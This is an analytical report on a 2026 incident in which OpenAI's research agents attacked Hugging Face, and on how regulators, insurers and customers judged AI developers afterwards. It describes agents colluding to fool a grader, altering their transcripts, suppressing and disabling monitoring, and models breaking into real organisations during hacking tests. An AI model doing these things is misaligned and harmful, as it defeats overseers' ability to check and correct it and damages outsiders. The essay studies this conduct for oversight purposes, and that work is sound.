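Critics object that OpenAI controlled the investigation. Common Dreams quotes two of them, Arnold and Llerena, who write that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent." They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, like the one that investigates American plane crashes. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have intellectual property to protect.

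Some of the critics' evidence comes from METR. In a footnote, it says the investigators knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating the redactions. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes as a result. Readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without these pressures.

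In METR's defence, OpenAI extended the investigation twice, each time after the investigators pointed out problems with the data, and the extra transcripts made the report more complete. METR says that it stands by its substantive conclusions and that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. A body with legal powers would have had the same millions of tokens to read, but it could have spent months reading them.

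The FAA also invited the outsiders who reviewed its approval of the 737 MAX, but the foreign aviation authorities on that panel could ban the plane from their own airspace if they weren't satisfied with the answers. METR could at most publish a complaint about its access or refuse to publish at all.

METR's work was independent in that OpenAI didn't pay for it or write its conclusions, but not in the choice of questions, the control of the evidence or the right to publish. The critics are right that these kinds of independence matter more after a serious failure. OpenAI's use of the word "independent" is also a problem. After California sued in November, a spokesperson listed "independent reports" among the steps the company had taken (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But METR hadn't assessed OpenAI's safeguards or planned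 repairs, and it hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

### Which findings hold up

The basic account is well supported. The messages and the transcripts are separate records, and the investigators could trace one to the other. Hugging Face also had evidence that OpenAI didn't control. Its investigators had already found one of OpenAI's server names and an outside account that the agents had used, and it had replaced some of the same stolen credentials that OpenAI later discovered. OpenAI's power to redact doesn't cast much doubt on the claim that 1,200 agents were plotting on its network, because OpenAI had every reason to want a less embarrassing story.

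METR's findings also deserve some trust where they contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the solutions to the test. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. METR's version fits the sequence of events better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says the agents had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They could already produce the right answers days before the attack, but expected the grader to disqualify answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version has some support, because the agents did download a related test's private dataset.

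A developer can replace a test whose answers were stolen, but hundreds of agents working together on ways to deceive a grader are a reason to doubt other automated tests too, including some in system cards.

The two reports also conflict over the altered records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different set of logs. If they don't, METR's finding is more believable, because METR gives an example where the transcript shows a different word from the one the command should have returned.

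METR's percentages are less certain than its account of events. It reports that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but some of its earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were around 50%. Changing the AI reviewer's instructions could evidently change such a figure a lot.

The reassuring findings need more caution. METR and OpenAI agree that the agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated grader rather than human reviewers. The evidence for this is the agents' own reasoning, much of it selected by Sol, a model that tended to interpret their behaviour favourably. METR's conclusion that no agent managed to erase the record of its past actions is also weak, because success would have removed the evidence. METR worries that Sol may also have erred in the other direction, by exaggerating how impressive and well organised the agents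 were.

The claims that matter most to customers received the least outside scrutiny. OpenAI says its own experiments showed that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. METR thought the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it didn't investigate this. Even a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack. By a rough calculation, it would have left seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that made the attack possible.

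### OpenAI's pause and its new monitoring

OpenAI also responded by slowing down. This could be better evidence of care than a promise, because a careless company would be less willing to give up time and computing power. But it counts as evidence only if outsiders can see that the company has given them up.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company gathered more evidence of safe behaviour from smaller runs. It had already stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it.

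The pause was probably expensive. OpenAI was facing a possible stock market listing and growing competition, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, which cites The Verge. The reason for the pause is less clear. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had also found that Astra, which it says took no part in the attack, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development in that case. If that commitment prompted the pause, the pause is better evidence that OpenAI kept an old promise than that it had learned from the break-in. Keeping the promise still deserves some credit, given that Anthropic withdrew a similar commitment in February, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing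 cyber capabilities* (2026) points out.

Outsiders could confirm very little of this. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay Astra's release. That supports the delay but not the pause in training, and the official was repeating what OpenAI had said. Astra's release on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement, was public. But OpenAI had never set a launch date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, so outsiders could not tell how long the delay was. They also did not know the size of the large training run or when it should have started.

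In the new, more elaborate monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June by making a pause the default when staff are unsure.

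An hour could still be a long time, because on 11 July, according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents took 86 minutes to go from preparing their first successful attack to reading confidential data from a Hugging Face server. The new system would therefore have to catch agents at an earlier stage, and OpenAI says the system would have done so.

OpenAI says that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That percentage is relative to those models, not to all of OpenAI's computing power, so if they used a third of the total, monitoring would use about 7% of it. Outsiders can't check the percentage or how much the monitoring covers, and a company could devote that much computing power to monitoring that works badly.

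Some evidence about how well the new system works came from outside OpenAI. In September, reports emerged that AI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as another message board. The Next Web compared this with the 20% figure and noted that OpenAI's monitoring hadn't surfaced the activity. The first signs of a link to OpenAI were only suggestive, but the European Commission then confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki (Fortune, 2026). How much this counts against the new system depends on whether the agents were running after OpenAI introduced it and whether it covered them.

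According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A company that only wanted to look safe would have kept that quiet, so the disclosure makes OpenAI's other reports somewhat more believable. But because agents could disable monitoring, a period without alerts is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

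## How regulators, insurers and customers responded after July 2026

After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, distrust spread to other AI developers, largely because people searched old records and found more break-ins. Officials mostly demanded information instead of cutting ties, and insurers had begun excluding AI risks well before the attack. Customers' reactions are harder to establish.

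### More break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude had got onto the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations affected, and neither had noticed a break-in.

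All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In the most harmful case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

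These tests took place in environments built by Irregular, an outside company that several developers use. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the test machines were online. Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as calling it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Google confirmed three break-ins on 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal wrote about them (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

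| Developer | Break-ins during Irregular's tests | Made public | How they came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three, the earliest in April 2026 | 30 July | Anthropic searched old records after OpenAI's announcement |
| Meta | One | 5 August | Unclear |
| Anthropic | A fourth, from January 2026 | September | Anthropic found it after collecting records for METR |
| Google | Three, in May 2026 | 18 September | Irregular says the relevant labs heard of the problem in late July |

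TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* says in its headline that Google kept the incidents quiet "for months". That is right if Google knew in May, but Sabin's account doesn't establish when Google found out. If Google learned of the incidents from Irregular's notice, it waited about seven weeks to disclose them. Even that delay could have misled a customer who moved from OpenAI to Google in August because Google had reported no break-ins.

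In 2026, distrust spread from OpenAI to the other three developers more because of new facts than general suspicion, since somebody had checked those developers and found similar problems. By contrast, Gorton and Metrick compared the panic of 2007 to shoppers giving up lettuce because regulators had found E. coli in spinach.

The eight break-ins at these three companies share a cause, so they aren't eight independent signs of carelessness. An unnamed source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so Irregular isn't solely to blame. The developers' failure to notice the break-ins is stronger evidence of carelessness, because a developer can monitor its own models' runs no matter who builds the test. Anthropic's oldest break-in went undiscovered for about seven months.

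One further case didn't involve Irregular. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so fixing Irregular's machines would not have prevented those actions.

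### Anthropic's first explanation

In July, Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had mostly behaved reasonably given what they believed. Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that Claude believed this.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It reran Mythos 5 from various points in the original record, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company now describes the behaviour as misalignment and says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed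 based on what Claude said.

The first search had also missed a whole set of records. After finding the fourth break-in in those records, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its hacking tests. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is more reassuring than the July search because it covered far more, but Anthropic was again using its own model to judge its models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an extendable eight-week investigation. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff may share confidential information with it, so it has broader access than it had at OpenAI.

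For people who rely on a developer's assurances, the correction matters as much as the break-ins. Anyone who accepted Anthropic's account in July had too favourable a view of its models for more than a month, and this didn't require Anthropic to lie. It makes sense to put less weight on any developer's first explanation of an incident, particularly after only a week's investigation.

### What officials did with the developers' word

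Officials who no longer trust a developer's account can ask for more detail, obtain evidence the developer didn't choose to offer, or penalise the developer. After July, officials mostly did the first two.

| Date in 2026 | Action | What it does to the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | 15 state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its records | Prepares to replace it |
| 24 August | The European Commission sends information requests | Discounts it |
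| August | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | Begins to replace it |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley asks OpenAI for answers and internal messages | Discounts it |
| November | California sues OpenAI | Seeks to punish OpenAI and impose changes |

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic had already told EU officials about their incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies*. The Commission then sent formal requests for information. A spokesman quoted in Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) said more than 30 companies had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) also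 linked the requests to the incidents.

The EU's safety inquiry was probably narrower than the figure of 30 companies suggests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright. The security questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models, and she didn't say how many. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, supports her account in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He writes that developers of models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most powerful ones, received additional questions. The figure is therefore poor evidence that distrust of safety claims had spread to 30 developers.

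Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. A developer can answer the question about access with a contract or a list of evaluators, which is easier to verify than a statement that it takes safety seriously.

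Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office wrote to the two companies about the break-ins after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. This is the strongest sign that the Commission trusted the companies' assurances less than before. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. If it doesn't, the Commission may have the right to ask about a company's released models but not to punish the company for what an unreleased one did.

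A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules is 3% of annual turnover, according to Euractiv. A regulation the Commission adopted on 20 July also lets it evaluate models itself, with access to source code where necessary and help from independent experts, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). The August requests used none of these stronger powers.

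Doing so on a large scale would be hard. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people. Anthropic's second search alone flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 242,000 for each person added.

In the United States, state attorneys general responded first. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports that they told OpenAI to preserve every record of the attack, including any notes its agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls. Such a demand takes little effort and has to come early because records can be altered, as when the intruder at DigiNotar tampered with the company's logs and OpenAI's agents changed some of their own transcripts.

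Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that the 15 states also called on OpenAI to stop its internal hacking tests immediately. The request was understandable because a test had caused the attack, but a complete halt would have kept OpenAI from finding out how dangerous its next model was. Moving the tests to properly isolated machines would have addressed the danger while losing less information.

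Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, then issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. His office is examining whether OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" broke the state's consumer protection law. The subpoena lets Alabama choose which documents to demand, whereas readers of OpenAI's August report saw only what OpenAI put in it.

Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his inquiry after reading that report. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). He also wanted internal messages about decisions by OpenAI's leaders. He thought the outside investigators had seen too little of what led to the attack and what followed (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley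 probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

Hawley also distrusted METR and Redwood's report, although he blamed OpenAI for the gaps in it. METR had been open about those gaps, so he could draw much of his case from the report itself. His letter still relied on OpenAI to supply the missing evidence, and a senator's letter, unlike a subpoena, doesn't compel an answer.

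On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST is not seeking damages and bases part of its case on OpenAI's own description of the attack. Relying on that description is sensible even if OpenAI is distrusted, because a company has little reason to claim falsely that 700 of its agents attacked somebody. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

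LASST also cites a California law that stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. If the court agrees that the law applies, OpenAI can't escape responsibility by showing that nobody told the agents to attack. But LASST must first show that it has the right to sue. Hugging Face isn't a party to the case, and LASST says it was itself harmed because it diverted staff and money to deal with the hack.

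California's lawsuit in November was the most severe response because it asked the court to order changes at OpenAI. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which could also produce a better account of events than OpenAI's.

None of these actions took an OpenAI product off the market. In June, the Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 offline over a bypass that nobody had shown to be harmful, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company. The amount of harm was evidently a poor predictor of how harshly officials would respond. Officials also had less to suspend in July, because most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI had already shut down.

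Safety claims that officials had once accepted became worth checking. This looks like the first half of the theory of financial panics without the second, in which lenders withdraw. Repo lenders who started to worry had to decide by the next morning and often couldn't check anything, so many withdrew. Officials had months to check, and they had legal ways to demand answers.

### Insurers had already begun to withdraw

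Insurers began moving away from covering AI risks at least a year before the attack. Rosanes reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that in July 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings, asked regulators in several states to approve optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, according to a figure from The Information cited in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper also reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

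Insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion. They wrote most current business policies before generative AI became common, and CSIS says there is general agreement that these policies cover it. A company loses that cover when its insurer adds the exclusion, usually at renewal. The "retreat" in the paper's title is therefore partly a forecast of what insurers will do.

Insurers had reasons, largely unrelated to any one developer's honesty, to prepare for a collapse in trust. CSIS says insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed controls exist. They also worry that many customers depend on the same few models, so one fault could cause thousands of claims at once.

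An example with invented numbers shows why this is so serious for an insurer. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. On average it pays

1,000 × 0.01 × $10 million = $100 million

a year. If the losses are independent, there will rarely be more than 20 of them, so $200 million is enough in almost every year. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model and lose money together when it fails, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. A good system card might persuade the insurer that the chance is 0.5% instead of 1%, and the bad year would still cost $10 billion.

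The exclusions CSIS and Rosanes describe apply to AI in general, so even a company that chose its developer carefully would lose its cover. This is like a repo lender refusing a whole class of collateral, whoever offers it.

After July, commentators identified several ways existing insurance policies might not cover an attack by AI agents. Rosanes points out that most cyber policies pay for break-ins by an unauthorised person or for malicious code that a person deployed. Nobody directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face could claim. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's insurance would cover harm its agents did to others. Neither company had disclosed a claim, so the policy wording remained untested.

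*When AI goes off-script*, a commentary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, recommends that at renewal insurers ask companies using autonomous agents to name the person accountable for each system, show what stops it from reaching other data, and produce a written list of what it must not do. The firm expects companies without such evidence to face higher premiums, restricted cover or exclusions. This is a forecast from lawyers who advise insurers, and neither Browne Jacobson nor Rosanes names an insurer that changed its prices or policy wording because of the attack.

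Some insurers do ask for evidence of this kind. CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters ask applicants structured questions about AI governance, and that another insurer, CFC, added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June, before the attack. But this part of the market is small, with policies paying at most $25–50 million per customer.

It is also early to judge, because if policies renew evenly through the year, only about 38% came up for renewal between 21 July and 5 December. An insurer that decided in August to exclude autonomous agents would still be covering them for most of its customers. Showing that the attack itself changed anything would require comparing similar customers who renewed before and after it, and ideally comparing OpenAI's customers with those of other developers. A general rise in exclusions could be a continuation of the earlier trend.

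### Whether customers ran

A run by customers would show up in cancelled contracts, agents with fewer permissions, and lower usage and revenue. The inquiries and the insurance commentary cover other matters, so they can't show whether this happened. Total revenue couldn't either, because a fast-growing company can lose its most cautious customers and still grow. It would be more useful to compare renewals at OpenAI with those at its rivals, or to compare customers who let agents act on live systems with those who use only a chatbot.

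The best-documented change in terms between business partners involved Irregular. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and later set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Google told Sabin that it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures. Both companies responded like repo lenders who demand more protection but keep lending. They could do so because they knew what had gone wrong and Irregular could fix it.

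Investors' reactions are hard to judge for a different reason. eMudhra's share price reacted at once to its weak keys, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in July. Both were still heading for stock market listings in the middle of August, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), but that shows only what the companies wanted to do, not what investors would pay. Meta and Google's parent company are listed, but they earn so much from advertising that their share prices would be a blunt measure of trust in their AI models. The interest rates that lenders charged OpenAI before and after 21 July would be a better measure.

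Some analysts who advise business buyers didn't react with alarm. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks in its subtitle whether the disclosure was a real worry or marketing. Constellation analyst Chirag Mehta jokingly paraphrased Anthropic as boasting, "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." A break-in does advertise a model's ability, as does a "Critical" rating, but one analyst's joke is weak evidence of what buyers thought.

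The evidence on public opinion is no stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in August that AI had "a crisis of trust", but he was describing a suspicion of companies, governments and the technology industry that he thinks goes back decades, rather than a response to the break-ins. To find an effect of the July attack, researchers would need polls in which similar people answered the same question before and after it.

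### Why customers might stay

If most customers did stay, contagion may itself have been one reason. Suppose a customer has $10 million at risk. It thinks the chance of losing it in a year is 3% with OpenAI and 1% with a rival, and moving would cost $150,000. Moving would then save

(0.03 − 0.01) × $10 million = $200,000

in the first year, so the customer moves. Then the rival discloses break-ins of its own, and the customer raises its estimate for the rival to 2%. Now moving would save only $100,000, so the customer stays with OpenAI, even though it trusts the industry less than before.

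Repo lenders who stopped accepting mortgage bonds could lend against government bonds instead. By late September, an American company that wanted an AI developer with no known break-in could no longer choose Anthropic, Google or Meta, so its safest alternative may have been to do the work without an agent. Giving up the agent makes sense only if the expected loss from using it exceeds what it earns. A 3% risk of a $10 million loss is an expected loss of $300,000, so a customer whose agent brings in $1 million would keep it.

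This explanation fits the first weeks less well. Until 30 July, only OpenAI had disclosed a break-in, so customers who wanted to leave could switch to a supplier that had not disclosed one.

The harm also fell on outsiders. OpenAI counted four victims of its test, according to Kanchwala, and Anthropic's and Google's models attacked organisations that had no part in their tests. The reported victims were harmed because an agent got into their systems, whether or not they were paying for one. A customer concerned only with its own losses could therefore leave its estimate of the risk unchanged. Outsiders faced more risk but had no contract they could cancel in response.

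Customers could also argue that they learned little about the product from the tests, because the models ran without the safeguards that customers get. When Anthropic checked those safeguards against its three main incidents, it found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three, while the automatic safety checks in Claude Code, its programming tool, would have blocked two. If Anthropic's test was sound, the results are fairly reassuring for customers, but a company that lets Claude Code act by itself might want to know more about the incident that Claude Code's checks would not have blocked.

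A customer who reasoned this way would still be exposed if a released product failed. CSIS says AI developers' contracts limit how much they will pay, leaving the business using the model to bear the rest of the loss. OpenAI's insurance reportedly covers up to about $300 million, and the customer's insurer may soon exclude AI. So customers weren't necessarily protected in July just because they escaped harm.

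Finally, safety claims may never have influenced many purchases. A company that bought a coding agent because it wrote good code had no reason to read OpenAI's claim about isolating its research models, or to reconsider the purchase when that claim failed. Amodei's view of public opinion supports this, since people who already distrust the industry have little trust to lose.

Contract terms could help distinguish these explanations. Customers who felt trapped would have stayed but asked for tighter limits, better records or more compensation, and would leave once a safer supplier appeared. Customers who thought the harm only affected others would have changed nothing after July, but would react quickly if an agent damaged a company like theirs. If safety claims never mattered to customers, even good news about safety would bring the developer no extra business. For July 2026, the second explanation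 has the most direct support, because it fits the reported break-ins at all four developers and doesn't depend on when the rivals disclosed theirs.

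## Which evidence keeps its value when the developer is distrusted

Customers who kept using AI agents after July 2026, and officials who sent questions instead of imposing bans, still had to decide what evidence would satisfy them. To settle doubts about its claims, a distrusted developer needs to do more than repeat them. It needs evidence that would be hard to produce if the claims were false.

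Three questions help in judging such evidence: who could have falsified it, how hard it would be for an outsider to check, and how much of the safety claim it covers. The table gives rough answers, and a good example of a weak kind of evidence can be worth more than a poor example of a strong kind.

| Evidence | Who could falsify it | Cost for an outsider to check | What it covers | Value once trust is gone |
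|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer statements | The developer | Often impossible to check | Anything the developer chooses | Low, except for admissions |
| Internal logs | The developer, an intruder or the model | High, and requires access | What the company recorded | Low, unless someone else has a copy |
| Outside evaluations | The developer, if it supplies the data; the model, if it recognises a test | High to repeat | The tests run, on the version tested | Medium to high, depending on access |
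| Government tests | The same, or a government that wants a certain result | High, because details are often secret | The tests run, on the version tested | Medium to high |
| Staff testimony | The speaker | Moderate, if there are other witnesses | What one person saw | High for accusations, lower for praise |
| Machine-checked proofs | Almost nobody | Low | One exact property of one program | High, but narrow |
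| Hardware attestations | The chip maker, or anyone who can tamper with the machine | Low | Which software is running | Depends on who controls the building |
| Costly actions | The developer, by misstating the reason or the cost | Low if public, high if internal | The company's priorities | Medium |
| Money at risk | Hardly anyone, if a court will enforce the contract | Low | The losses named in the contract | High, up to the limit |

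Evidence that is hard to fake usually covers only a small part of what people want to know. A proof can establish that a program never crashes, but nobody can yet prove that a chatbot won't help a terrorist.

### How far one test can restore belief

In the earlier illustration, one false claim cut a relying party's belief in each of the developer's other claims from 96% to 77%. Suppose an outside assessor now tests one of those other claims, using a test that passes 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If the claim passes, belief rises to

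(0.77 × 0.95) / (0.77 × 0.95 + 0.23 × 0.10) ≈ 97%

which is slightly higher than before the incident. A customer who would have to pay $1 million for a check of its own could again put more than $30 million at risk without one, compared with $4.3 million just after the incident. The developer takes a real risk by allowing such a test, because a failure would cut belief to 16%.

Now suppose the assessor has to work from data that the developer supplies. The developer may have left out bad results, deliberately or not, so more false claims get through. If 70% of them pass, belief reaches only

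(0.77 × 0.95) / (0.77 × 0.95 + 0.23 × 0.70) ≈ 82%

and the customer's limit rises only to about $5.5 million. Both tests pass true claims equally often, so the whole difference comes from how many false claims they catch. Even two tests on developer data, with independent errors, would bring belief only to 86%.

A developer can also weaken a good test by choosing which results to publish. If it commissions three tests of the better kind and publishes a single pass, a false claim has a 27% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.9^3). A reader who knew this would put the probability that the claim is true at about 93%. But most readers wouldn't know how many tests the developer had ordered.

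These numbers are invented, and real assessors rarely know how many false claims their tests would miss. But they can find out who supplied the data and who could stop publication, which is often enough to tell which example a real test resembles.

### The developer's own statements and logs

A developer's statement is more believable when it damages the developer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, which no customer could have discovered. Anthropic had little reason to invent the gap, so even a reader who distrusts the company can accept that the gap was at least as bad as Anthropic admitted.

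It is harder to decide what such an admission implies about the company's other claims. Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic improved because he had expected mistakes at least this bad but hadn't expected the company to disclose them all. That is reasonable, but a calculating developer could admit one fault so that people are less likely to suspect it of hiding a worse one.

Internal logs can record conduct that no outside test covers, but the people and models under suspicion may be able to change them, as OpenAI's agents did with some of their transcripts. The logs' value also depends on the system that collects them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account of a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI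 says it has patched the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

A log is stronger evidence if another organisation has a copy or a matching record, as with the public logs of web certificates. Some internal facts are also hard to lie about because so many people know them. One of the most useful facts METR obtained from Anthropic was the date each model became available to most employees, and a lie about that date would need hundreds of people to go along with it.

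### Outside evaluations that use the developer's data

Outside evaluations in 2026 often resembled the test that brought belief only to 82%. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

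A developer's answers to questionnaires have some value. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results for GPT-5 weren't misleading. A direct question makes it harder for a company to mislead by omission, because the company has to tell the truth, lie or visibly refuse to answer. But after a serious incident, people may doubt the answers too.

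Anthropic had even more control over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers its August risk report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Readers can give them credit for saying so, but if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers might never have known it existed.

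METR got much deeper access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

This access exposed a problem that readers of the public risk report couldn't have found. Anthropic had put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold in that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97,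 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it wasn't a lie, but it understated the acceleration by leaving out the possibility that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones, so the filing only partly supports METR's finding.

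METR had found another error in Anthropic's February report, whose summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had since tested the model itself and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. Evidence from outside the company supported a conclusion that the company's own evidence hadn't established.

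Readers can check much less of METR's November study than METR could check of Anthropic's report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised METR. The published benchmark analysis gives 1.9, but other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. From these results alone, a reader could conclude that the speed-up was small or nearly threefold.

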